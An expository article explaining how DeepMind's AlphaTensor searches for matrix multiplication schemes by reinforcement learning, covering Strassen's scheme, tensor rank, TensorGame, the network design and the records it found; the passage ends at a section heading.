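# AlphaTensor and AlphaDev: finding faster algorithms by reinforcement learning, and what it costs

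## What is a faster algorithm, and how can a machine search for one?

An algorithm is a finite list of steps that turns any input of a given kind into the right output. For example, a sorting algorithm puts a list of numbers in order, and a matrix multiplication algorithm computes the product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Many algorithms can do the same job, and some take much less work than others. For most of the history of computing, people found the faster ones by hand, sometimes with the help of search programs. AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023), two systems from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, use a neural network to search for them. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a score and changes itself to score higher. AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaDev looks mostly for short routines that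 sort a handful of numbers.

The tasks are small, but computers repeat them constantly. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, which introduced AlphaDev, wrote that basic routines such as sorting run trillions of times a day. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, pointed out that matrix multiplication underlies image processing, speech recognition, computer graphics and weather simulation. Saving a few percent on each run can therefore justify a lot of searching.

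### Three measures of speed

A "faster" algorithm can mean at least three things. Mathematicians who study matrix multiplication usually mean one that uses fewer multiplications, which they can count with pen and paper and which are the same for every computer. Programmers who work close to the hardware can mean one that uses fewer machine instructions, the elementary commands that a processor carries out, such as "copy this value" or "compare these two". It can also mean one with lower latency, the measured time the program takes to run, which is what users ultimately care about.

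The three measures often agree, but not always. A count of multiplications leaves out the additions, the movement of data between memory and processor, and the work of the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which AlphaTensor searched for methods that ran quickly on two particular chips. It found methods that used as many multiplications as the usual fast method and more additions, but ran faster because the compiler could fuse the extra operations efficiently. Methods tuned to one chip did less well on the other, so latency depends on the machine as well as the algorithm.

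Instruction counts are also an imperfect measure of speed, because some instructions take longer than others and a modern processor executes several at once when none of them has to wait for another's result. Jumps make the count less reliable still, since they let a program skip some instructions and repeat others. Mankowitz and colleagues found that program length correlated with latency in branchless code, which executes the same instructions for every input, but not always in code with branches. They therefore optimised the branching programs for measured time, running each one on 100 machines and taking the fifth percentile of the measurements.

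A shorter program can be slower, even when it sorts only three numbers. AlphaDev's version has 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, wrote a plain C++ version that two common compilers turn into 18 instructions. In all six benchmark set-ups, which covered different compilers and processors, AlphaDev's version took between 6 and 29 percent longer after Neri subtracted the overhead of the test itself. These are small benchmarks by one person. Neri also wrote a 14-instruction version that contains a loop. The processor may execute some of its instructions more than once, so a program's length is a poor guide even to how many instructions run.

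### Strassen's scheme

The count of multiplications has the longest history of the three, and a single example from 1969 explains most of it. Take two 2 × 2 matrices and number their entries row by row: a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ for the first and b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ for the second. The method taught in school computes the product's four entries as

- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

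That takes 8 multiplications and 4 additions. The German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that 7 multiplications are enough. His scheme (an explicit recipe for multiplying matrices of a fixed size with a stated number of multiplications) first forms these products:

- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
- m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
- m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
- m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
- m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

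It then combines them by addition and subtraction alone:

- c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₃ = m₂ + m₄
- c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

We can check c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ by multiplying out each product. The first, m₁, gives a₁b₁ + a₁b₄ + a₄b₁ + a₄b₄. Then m₄ gives a₄b₃ − a₄b₁, −m₅ gives −a₁b₄ − a₂b₄, and m₇ gives a₂b₃ + a₂b₄ − a₄b₃ − a₄b₄. Everything cancels except a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, which is the correct value of c₁.

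Strassen's scheme is not worth using on a single pair of 2 × 2 matrices of numbers, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. It becomes useful when applied to blocks. The check above did not depend on the entries being numbers, or on a product of two entries being the same in either order, so each aᵢ and bᵢ may itself be a matrix. Cutting two large matrices into four blocks each and applying the scheme turns their product into 7 smaller products instead of 8, and the blocks can then be cut again in the same way. Adding two blocks takes work proportional to the number of entries, while multiplying them takes far more, so for large enough blocks the saved multiplication outweighs the extra additions.

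When Strassen's scheme cuts matrices all the way down to single numbers, it reduces the total number of operations only if the matrices are large. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it takes about 282 million multiplications, against 1,074 million by the school method, a saving of 74 percent. With additions and subtractions included, the totals are about 1.97 billion and 2.15 billion operations, a saving of only 8 percent. At 512 × 512, the school method needs fewer operations in total. Practical implementations therefore stop cutting early and multiply the remaining blocks in the ordinary way.

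### Matrix multiplication as a tensor

Strassen found his scheme by ingenuity. To search for others, a machine needs a form in which every possible scheme is the same kind of object. A three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor, provides that form.

For 2 × 2 matrices, the array is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 cells. The first coordinate selects an entry of the first matrix, the second an entry of the second matrix, and the third an entry of the result. Cell (i, j, k) holds 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ belongs in cₖ, and 0 otherwise. Since c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, the cells (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1) hold 1. Each of the four outputs has two such cells, so the cube contains eight 1s and fifty-six 0s. This cube is the matrix multiplication tensor, T. It describes the multiplication task, so it is the same for every pair of 2 × 2 matrices.

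A rank-one tensor is a cube built from three lists of numbers, u, v and w, by putting u(i) · v(j) · w(k) into cell (i, j, k). It corresponds to a single multiplication. The list u gives the combination of a's in the left factor, v gives the combination of b's in the right factor, and w gives the outputs to which the product is added. Strassen's m₁ multiplies a₁ + a₄ by b₁ + b₄ and is added to c₁ and c₄, so all three of its lists are (1, 0, 0, 1). Its cube has eight 1s, but T has a 1 in only two of those cells. The other six 1s are surplus, and Strassen's remaining six products have to cancel them.

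Suppose now that someone has found R rank-one tensors that add up to T, so that in every cell

T(i, j, k) = u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + … + u_R(i)v_R(j)w_R(k).

A scheme with R multiplications follows. For each r from 1 to R, it computes the product m_r = (u_r(1)a₁ + u_r(2)a₂ + …)(v_r(1)b₁ + v_r(2)b₂ + …). It then sets cₖ = w₁(k)m₁ + … + w_R(k)m_R. When this is multiplied out, aᵢbⱼ appears exactly T(i, j, k) times in cₖ, as the definition of the matrix product requires. The school method is the case R = 8, with one term for each 1 in the cube, and Strassen's scheme is the case R = 7. A computer can prove a scheme correct almost instantly by adding up the terms and comparing the sum with T, cell by cell. A search program can therefore try any guess, because this check rejects every wrong scheme.

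The smallest possible R is the tensor rank of T. For 2 × 2 matrices the rank is 7, so no scheme can use fewer multiplications than Strassen's. For 3 × 3 matrices the rank is unknown. The best known scheme in standard arithmetic (with ordinary numbers) uses 23 multiplications, and mathematicians have proved that at least 19 are needed. The rank of an ordinary two-dimensional matrix is easy to compute, but Fawzi and colleagues stressed that finding low-rank decompositions of three-dimensional tensors is NP-hard. This means that no one knows a method that stays fast as the tensors grow, and most experts doubt that one exists. For n × n matrices the tensor is a cube with n² cells along each side, so it has 4,096 cells for 4 × 4 matrices and 15,625 for 5 × 5.

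When a scheme for small matrices is applied recursively to large ones, its number of multiplications determines how fast the work grows. Suppose a scheme multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications, and let N = nᵏ. Cutting each N × N matrix into an n × n grid of blocks leaves R smaller products, cutting the blocks again leaves R², and after k rounds there are Rᵏ multiplications of single numbers. Because R = n^(log_n R), this total equals N^(log_n R). The additions do not change the exponent as long as R is larger than n². Strassen's scheme multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications, and log₂ 7 is about 2.807, so the work grows like N^2.807. The school method uses 8, which gives N³. Using Strassen's scheme twice on 4 × 4 matrices takes 49 multiplications and gives the same exponent, while a scheme with 48 would lower it to about 2.792. Researchers try to save even one multiplication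 in a small scheme because doing so lowers the exponent for matrices of every size.

How low the exponent can go is a separate question, and there were large advances on it in 2026. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, define the exponent of matrix multiplication as the lower limit of the powers of n that bound the growth of the tensor rank. Decades of work had brought the upper bound to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI proved an upper bound of 9/4 (2.25) over the complex numbers, and Amanov and colleagues extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In November OpenAI released a long manuscript arguing that 9/4 is also a lower bound. Maier (2026) explains the argument for general readers in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The manuscript came with a version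 of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Two separate checking programs accepted the Lean version after an independent rebuild, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

This barely affects the search for small schemes. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) gave an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4, but called it "galactic", meaning that its constant factors are too large for practical use. The lower bound also settles little at small sizes. Maier reports that OpenAI's manuscript gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices that comes to 12, far fewer than any known method uses. AlphaTensor works on these small cases.

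### Two arithmetics

A scheme is an identity between sums and products, and whether it holds depends on the rules for adding. Besides standard arithmetic, researchers often work modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Every number is then its own negative, so adding and subtracting give the same result.

Strassen's scheme shows the difference if one replaces all its minus signs by plus signs. The formula for c₁ then gives

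a₁b₁ + a₂b₃ + 2(a₁b₄ + a₂b₄ + a₄b₁ + a₄b₃ + a₄b₄).

Modulo 2, the bracket disappears because 2 = 0, so the scheme is correct, but it is wrong in standard arithmetic. Working modulo 2 also means that a cell of the cube that should hold 0 may hold any even number, so more schemes qualify. Putting the minus signs back repairs the scheme in this example, but for some others no choice of signs works, and they remain valid only modulo 2.

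Converting a scheme from standard arithmetic to arithmetic modulo 2 is easier than the reverse. Fawzi and colleagues note that if a scheme has only whole-number coefficients and is correct in standard arithmetic, it is also correct in every other arithmetic of this kind, including modulo 2. A scheme with a coefficient of ½ does not carry over, because you cannot divide by 2 modulo 2. Tensor rank can therefore differ between the two systems, and a record in one is not automatically a record in the other. Results modulo 2 are useful in coding theory, for instance, but they do not speed up the multiplication of ordinary numbers in a neural network or a weather model.

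### The AlphaZero loop

When the target is fixed and results can be checked automatically, searching for a scheme resembles a puzzle in which the player makes one move at a time and tries to reach the target in as few moves as possible. DeepMind already had a general method for learning to choose moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev both extend AlphaZero.

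1. A neural network receives the current position and produces two outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible move, high for moves that look promising. The value is a single number, the final result to expect from this position.
2. Before each real move, the program looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations and builds them into a branching tree. At each branching point it favours moves that have a high policy probability, have led to positions of high value and have had few visits so far. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value flows back to the moves that led there.
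3. The program counts how often the search visited each move from the current position, turns the counts into probabilities and picks its real move from them. It repeats this until the game ends and the rules supply the result.
4. The finished games become training data. The learner, the part of the system that updates the network, adjusts it so that its policy comes closer to the search's move probabilities and its value closer to the actual result. The actors, the parts that play, use the updated network for the next games.

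The second step makes the loop improve. Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and after 800 simulations the search has visited them 200, 560 and 40 times. Looking ahead has shown that the second move is better than it first appeared. The shares of visits, 25, 70 and 5 percent, become the training target, so next time the network gives the second move the highest probability before any search begins. The search then starts from better guesses and can look further ahead with the same amount of computation.

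In symbols, let p be the policy, v the value, π the probabilities from the search and z the result of the game, which is −1, 0 or +1 in chess. Training minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's. The third keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large, and the constant c sets the strength of this term.

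In chess this was enough to overtake Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network, so those four hours involved a very large amount of computing. The trained program searched about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. A good policy had largely replaced brute speed, which makes the approach attractive for problems where the search space is too large to enumerate.

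Using the loop to find algorithms requires removing the opponent and replacing win or loss with a score for the resulting algorithm. Each move adds one multiplication to a scheme in AlphaTensor's game and one instruction to a program in AlphaDev's.

### From scratch or with prior knowledge

AlphaZero was given only the rules and began with random play. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), its ancestor AlphaGo first learned from databases of existing games, and AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play instead. A program that searches for algorithms can likewise start without known algorithms as examples or starting points, or it can start with knowledge that people have already gathered.

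DeepMind describes both AlphaTensor and AlphaDev as trained from scratch. Fawzi and colleagues report that AlphaTensor started without knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's scheme before finding new ones. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can discover algorithms without being shown existing ones. But the system still relied on human knowledge. People chose the game, its permitted moves and its score, and the AlphaTensor team also designed a network suited to tensors, generated artificial practice problems and built in known symmetries of the task.

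A search can also use prior knowledge more directly. With a warm start, it begins from an algorithm that already works and tries to improve it. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad text and code and then applied to many tasks, and its training data usually includes Strassen's scheme and the standard sorting routines. Such a head start can greatly shorten the search, but it may also keep the search close to ideas that people have already had. Pretraining also requires computing, though this is done before the particular task comes up and serves many other tasks as well.

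## How does AlphaTensor search for ways to multiply matrices?

AlphaTensor turns the search for a scheme into a single-player game called TensorGame. The board is a tensor, and the player tries to reduce all its entries to zero in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor plays the game using the AlphaZero loop, but Fawzi and colleagues had to change several parts of the loop because TensorGame has far more possible moves than chess or Go and its board is harder for a neural network to process.

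### The rules of TensorGame

The starting position S₀ is the matrix multiplication tensor T. In move t the player writes down three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The game then subtracts the rank-one tensor built from them, so that in every cell

Sₜ(i, j, k) = Sₜ₋₁(i, j, k) − u(i)v(j)w(k).

The numbers in the lists must come from {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2} for standard arithmetic and {0, 1} for arithmetic modulo 2. Each move subtracts one point from the score. The game ends when every cell holds 0, so finishing in R moves gives a score of −R.

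A weak player might never clear the board, so the game also stops after 125 moves, the number of multiplications the school method uses for 5 × 5 matrices. If anything is left, the player gets a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the tensor rank of the remainder, which is the fewest moves that would clear it. Fawzi and colleagues use a bound because nobody can compute the rank itself quickly. They cut the remaining cube into flat slices, compute the rank of each slice as an ordinary matrix, and add up these ranks. A slice of rank r is a sum of r rank-one pieces, so r further moves would clear it if the player could use any coefficients. A game that stops with slice ranks adding up to 30 therefore scores −155. Because the bound is never smaller than the true rank, the player gains nothing by running out of moves on purpose.

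The 2 × 2 tensor is small enough to play by hand. It has eight 1s, and the school method removes them one at a time. Its first move, u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 0), clears cell (1, 1, 1) and changes nothing else. Seven similar moves finish the game with a score of −8. Strassen's seven products score −7, but the board looks quite different along the way. His first product clears two of the 1s but puts a −1 into six cells that held 0. The number of non-zero cells develops as follows when the products come in the order m₁ to m₇:

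| Moves played | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Strassen's scheme | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | |

After five of Strassen's seven moves, the board has as many non-zero cells as at the start. A player that cleared as many cells as possible with each move would remove the 1s one at a time and finish with a score of −8. The slice bound is also a poor guide, because it rises from 8 to 10 after Strassen's first move even though six more moves are enough. Following simple measures of progress therefore leads away from the best game, so the network has to learn a better measure.

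When the remaining tensor reaches zero, the subtracted terms add up to T, so the scheme is correct however the player chose them. A badly trained network may waste moves or miss a good scheme, but any game it finishes gives a valid one. Every coefficient is a whole number, so nothing is rounded. Numerical optimisation, the main computational approach before AlphaTensor, instead adjusts coefficients continuously until the error is small. According to Fawzi and colleagues, it yields approximate schemes, and making these exact often takes a lot of expert work for large tensors. A finished game with a score of −R shows that the tensor rank is at most R, but doesn't prove that the scheme is the shortest possible.

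### Choosing from too many moves

A chess or Go player chooses among at most a few hundred moves. In TensorGame, a move for n × n matrices consists of 3n² numbers, so the number of possible triples grows very quickly:

| Matrices | Numbers per move | Triples in standard arithmetic | Triples modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 4,096 |
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 3.6 × 10³³ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
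| 5 × 5 | 75 | 2.6 × 10⁵² | 3.8 × 10²² |

Some of these triples represent the same move. For example, flipping all the signs in both u and v leaves the product unchanged. AlphaTensor's training examples therefore use the version where the first non-zero entries of u and v are positive, and the search merges any duplicates that the network still produces. Counting duplicates as one move reduces the number of possible moves only by a factor of about four.

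AlphaZero's network assigns a probability to every legal move, which is impossible in TensorGame, where there are 10³³ of them. At each new position AlphaTensor instead draws 32 moves from its policy, and the tree search considers only those. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method and proved that, as K grows, searching over a sample of K moves gives the same improved policy as searching over all moves, with a variance that shrinks like 1/K. The paper also tested the method in Go, where play stayed strong with only a small fraction of the moves sampled. The proof gives little assurance when K is only 32, so AlphaTensor depends on its policy being good enough for useful moves to appear in the sample.

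The search then divides its effort between the sampled moves. For each move a, it records the number of visits N(a), the average value Q(a) of the positions that followed, and the share π̂(a) of the 32 samples that were this move. Each simulation follows the move with the largest

Q(a) + c · π̂(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)),

where c is about 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. Suppose the policy drew one move 8 times and another only once, and the position has had 100 visits. If the search has already tried the frequent move 15 times and the rare one never, their bonuses are 0.20 and 0.39. The search now tries the rare move, unless the frequent one has a sufficiently higher Q. AlphaTensor runs 200 such simulations before each real move early in training and 800 after 50,000 training steps.

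The order of subtractions does not matter, so many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Strassen's seven moves can be played in 13,700 different sequences, counting unfinished ones, but these lead to only 128 different positions. The search stores the positions it has already seen in a transposition table. When another sequence reaches one of them, the search recognises it and pools the statistics instead of exploring the position again.

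The search also takes risks that a chess program would avoid. If one position always takes 50 more moves to finish, and another takes 55 three times out of four and 47 otherwise, the first is better on average. But TensorGame has no opponent and no chance events, so a 47-move finish only has to be found once to give a scheme that anyone can reuse. Fawzi and colleagues therefore had the network predict a range of possible results, and the search uses the average of the predictions above the 75th percentile.

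In a related task using arithmetic modulo 17, a single move could be any of more than 10²⁹ triples (u, v, w), so the team split each move into three. The player chose u, v and w one at a time, and the game subtracted the term only after the third choice. Each choice was a list of eight numbers, with about 7 billion possibilities. This made the games longer, but Fawzi and colleagues found that having fewer options per move outweighed that drawback.

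### A network for reading tensors

The network receives the current tensor, the last seven moves and the move number. Its main part, the torso, turns these into a description of the position. One output branch uses this description to produce the policy, and another uses it to produce the value.

The torso uses attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind modern language models. In attention, each element of the input collects information from other elements, using weights that the network learns to compute. Applying this to every cell of the cube at once would take a lot of computation, so AlphaTensor first lays the cube out as three flat grids. In one grid, the rows correspond to entries of the first matrix and the columns to entries of the second. The other two grids pair each input matrix with the output. Each square of a grid holds 512 numbers, computed from the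 line of cells behind it and the other inputs.

For 5 × 5 matrices this gives three grids of 625 squares, or 1,875 in total. The torso takes two grids at a time, places them side by side and lets only squares in the same line exchange information. Each pair of grids has 25 lines of 50 squares, so the three pairs require about 190,000 comparisons, compared with about 3.5 million if every square attended to every other. The torso repeats this procedure eight times, so information still reaches every part of the cube. Fawzi and colleagues report that this needed less computation and was more accurate than ordinary attention. The design also ignores the order of rows and columns, which suits the task because shuffling the slices of a tensor does not change its rank.

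The policy branch generates a move one token at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence. Each token is a short group of numbers from the lists u, v and w, and the branch chooses it based on the position and the tokens already chosen. If a token covered three numbers, for example, it would have 5³ = 125 possible values, and a move with 75 numbers would take 25 choices. This keeps the number of options at each step small while still allowing every possible move. The probability of the whole move is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

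The value branch outputs eight numbers that estimate evenly spaced quantiles of the distribution of final scores. Training fits each number to its quantile by penalising low and high guesses unequally. For the highest quantile, a guess that is too low is penalised 15 times as much as one that is too high by the same small amount, so the estimate settles near the best results that the position has led to. The search takes its risk-seeking value from the top of this distribution.

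This design still limits the size of the problems AlphaTensor can handle. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the system to remove resource-intensive operations from programs for quantum computers. Its tensors were symmetric, so the system could require u = v = w and use one grid instead of three. For tensors of size 30, the new network ran about four times as fast and used a third of the memory, and the number of possible moves modulo 2 fell from 2⁹⁰ to 2³⁰. The adapted system could handle tensors of up to size 72, compared with 25 for AlphaTensor. The same shortcut doesn't work for general matrix multiplication, because a scheme usually needs different lists for its two inputs and its output.

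Fawzi and colleagues published the schemes and pseudocode for the network, but according to *Reusability Report* (2025), AlphaTensor's code was not public. Anyone who wants to rebuild it therefore has to start from a description.

### Practice problems built backwards

Random moves almost never reduce a large tensor to zero, so an untrained AlphaTensor would have very few successes to learn from. Its designers therefore created examples with known solutions. Finding a short decomposition of a given tensor is hard, but it is easy to choose some rank-one terms and add them up to make a tensor whose decomposition is already known.

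Fawzi and colleagues generated 5 million of these synthetic demonstrations. For each one, a program chose how many terms to use, between 1 and the move limit, and filled the lists with random numbers. In standard arithmetic, each number had an 80 percent chance of being 0, a 9.9 percent chance each of being 1 or −1, and a 0.1 percent chance each of being 2 or −2. In arithmetic modulo 2, each number was equally likely to be 0 or 1. The program redrew any term that was zero everywhere. The network then learned to predict one of the terms from their sum.

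In the first 10,000 training steps, 90 percent of the training examples were demonstrations and 10 percent came from AlphaTensor's own games. After that, 25 percent were demonstrations, 70 percent came from ordinary games and 5 percent came from the 1,000 best games so far. The team also made an extra example from each finished game by swapping its last move with a randomly chosen earlier one, which is valid because the order of moves does not matter.

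The demonstrations contain no known multiplication schemes, so they are consistent with DeepMind's description of AlphaTensor as trained from scratch. But they do teach the network the general skill of decomposing sums of sparse terms before it has had any success with matrix multiplication. Random tensors have different properties from the matrix multiplication tensor, so it was not obvious that practice on them would help with matrix multiplication. Fawzi and colleagues found that training on both demonstrations and games worked substantially better than training on either alone.

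### The same problem in 100,000 bases

The tensor T depends on how one writes down the matrices. Instead of the entries a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄, one could describe a matrix by a₁ + a₂, a₂, a₃ and a₄, which contain the same information. Such a change of basis produces a different-looking cube for the same multiplication. If M is the matrix of the change, the new cube is

T′(i, j, k) = Σ M(i, a) M(j, b) M(k, c) T(a, b, c),

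where the sum runs over all a, b and c. Its rank is the same as before. If the player breaks T′ down into R terms, multiplying each of their lists by the inverse of M gives a scheme with R multiplications for the original problem.

AlphaTensor uses changes of basis to turn one puzzle into many. Before training, a program generates 100,000 of them at random. Each game starts from the tensor in one of these bases, except for about two games in a thousand, which use the original form. A short solution in any basis is enough, and the different starting positions make the games more varied.

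Each random matrix is the product of two triangular matrices with 1 or −1 on the diagonal. Of the other entries that may vary, 98.5 percent are 0 and the rest are 1 or −1. For a cube with 25 cells a side, the two factors together have only about nine non-zero entries off their diagonals. The product's determinant is always 1 or −1, so its inverse contains only whole numbers, and a whole-number solution remains one when AlphaTensor converts it back. Each of the cube's three dimensions could have its own change of basis, but using the same matrix for all three worked better in early experiments.

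AlphaTensor applies a simpler transformation each time the search uses the network. It renumbers the entries and flips some of their signs, runs the network on the transformed position to get moves, and converts those moves back. It chooses from 100 of these signed permutations, drawn at the start of the experiment, and also applies them to the training examples. This gives the network less opportunity to rely on an arbitrary numbering of the entries. Any change of basis could be used here, but signed permutations are particularly fast to compute.

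### One agent for all sizes up to 5

AlphaTensor trains one agent to multiply n × m by m × p matrices for all n, m and p up to 5, instead of training a separate network for each size. Each game begins with a random choice of size. Because the network takes an input of fixed dimensions, AlphaTensor pads smaller tensors with zeros to 25 × 25 × 25. The tensor for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices, for example, takes up 64 of the 15,625 cells.

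Small cases are easier to solve, and what the network learns from them can help it solve larger ones. For 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2, an agent trained only on that size found schemes with 49 multiplications, the same number as Strassen's method, while an agent trained on all sizes found one with 47.

To find out where the help came from, Fawzi and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch, with solutions to two smaller problems among its demonstrations: multiplying 3 × 3 by 3 × 4 matrices, and 3 × 4 by 4 × 4. The agent very quickly found 47-multiplication schemes for 4 × 4 again. It did not when given solutions to only one of the two problems. The agent therefore apparently combines patterns from several smaller schemes, but the experiment does not show which patterns. It does show that known schemes can be useful as examples, although AlphaTensor had to find them itself in the main runs.

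The team trained another agent on standard arithmetic and arithmetic modulo 2 together. For standard arithmetic, it found different schemes from those of an agent trained on standard arithmetic alone, but none that used fewer multiplications.

### What the fixed coefficients rule out

The network can only choose from a finite list of numbers, which someone has to fix in advance. Modulo 2, this excludes nothing, because 0 and 1 are the only numbers. In standard arithmetic, the list {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2} excludes larger whole numbers and all fractions. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaTensor may therefore miss efficient schemes, and suggest letting a future version search for the list as well.

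Changes of basis loosen the restriction somewhat. A list that begins 2, 2 in one basis can begin 4, 2 in another. Some of the 49-multiplication schemes that AlphaTensor found for 4 × 4 matrices contain −3 and −4, which the network could not have written directly. AlphaTensor still can't produce fractions, because the team allowed only changes of basis that keep whole numbers whole. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) points out that a more general change of basis can turn a scheme that uses only −1, 0 and 1 into one with fractions, and the other way round.

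AlphaTensor's best result for 4 × 4 matrices in standard arithmetic was 49 multiplications. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) started from a 48-multiplication scheme with complex numbers and found a change of basis that left only ordinary fractions. Their version works wherever one can divide by 2. AlphaTensor could not have found this scheme, because it searched only for schemes with whole-number coefficients. A whole-number scheme with 48 multiplications might still exist, and AlphaTensor could have missed it for other reasons.

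Fractions are common in the best schemes for other sizes too. Perminov (2026), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats*, surveyed 680 formats from 2 × 2 up to 16 × 16 matrices. For 276 of them, the best known number of multiplications can be reached with only −1, 0 and 1. Another 117 need larger whole numbers, and the remaining 287, about 42 percent, need fractions. The true share that needs fractions is probably smaller, because these figures cover only the schemes found so far, and Perminov's search found whole-number versions of 68 schemes that had previously required fractions. Schemes that use only −1, 0 and 1 have a practical advantage because they involve no multiplication by constants.

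## What did AlphaTensor find, and did it make multiplication faster in practice?

For every size up to 5 × 5, AlphaTensor matched or beat the best known number of multiplications. Fawzi and colleagues report new records for five sizes:

| Matrices | Arithmetic | School method | Previous record | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | modulo 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 |
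| 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 | standard | 60 | 48 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | standard | 80 | 64 | 63 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | standard | 100 | 80 | 76 |

The three schemes for standard arithmetic also work modulo 2. Ordinary search programs have since lowered some of these numbers.

The 4 × 4 result stands out because the previous best method, Strassen's scheme applied twice, dated from 1969. Used recursively, the new scheme lowers the exponent from 2.807 to about 2.778, but only modulo 2. The three record schemes in standard arithmetic have higher exponents than Strassen's, so they help mainly with matrices whose dimensions do not divide neatly into 2 × 2 blocks. A scheme for a rectangular shape can be rearranged to work for the same three dimensions in a different order. Three such versions of the 76-multiplication scheme combine into one for 100 × 100 matrices with 76³ = 438,976 multiplications, which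 gives an exponent of 2.821. The other two schemes give 2.821 and 2.836.

### Larger sizes from small schemes

A record for a small matrix size can improve the results for many larger sizes. For example, to multiply a 5 × 8 matrix by an 8 × 10 matrix, one can split the first into two 2 × 4 blocks above two 3 × 4 blocks, and the second into four 4 × 5 blocks. Adding a row of zeros to each 2 × 4 block makes all the blocks of the first matrix 3 × 4. Strassen's scheme then applies to the blocks, and each multiplication it uses is of a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 matrix.

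Three of its seven products need one fewer row than the others. In m₃ and m₅, the left factor contains only upper blocks, whose last row is zero. The product m₇ contributes only to c₁, whose last row is also zero and need not be computed. These three products therefore multiply 2 × 4 by 4 × 5 matrices, which takes 33 multiplications each. The other four multiply 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 matrices, which takes 47 each with AlphaTensor's scheme. The total is 3 × 33 + 4 × 47 = 287. Using the older 48-multiplication scheme for those four products gives 291, the previous record.

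Fawzi and colleagues automated this procedure by trying each of AlphaTensor's schemes as the outer scheme, where Strassen's is used here, with every placement of the zeros. For 9 × 9 matrices, a 15-multiplication scheme for 2 × 3 by 3 × 3 matrices gives nine block products that take 40 multiplications each and six that take 23 each, or 498 in total. The search improved the records for more than 70 sizes with dimensions up to 12.

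### Why the 47 multiplications work only modulo 2

Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert the 47- and 96-multiplication schemes to standard arithmetic by keeping every 0 and letting each 1 become either 1 or −1. They used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once, to prove that no choice of signs works for any of these schemes.

This proof covers only one kind of repair. The solver did not consider versions with a 2 in place of a 0, or a 3 in place of a 1, which could work because these pairs are equal modulo 2. The proof also does not rule out an unrelated 47-multiplication scheme in standard arithmetic, where later work has reached 48.

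### Thousands of ways to use 49 multiplications

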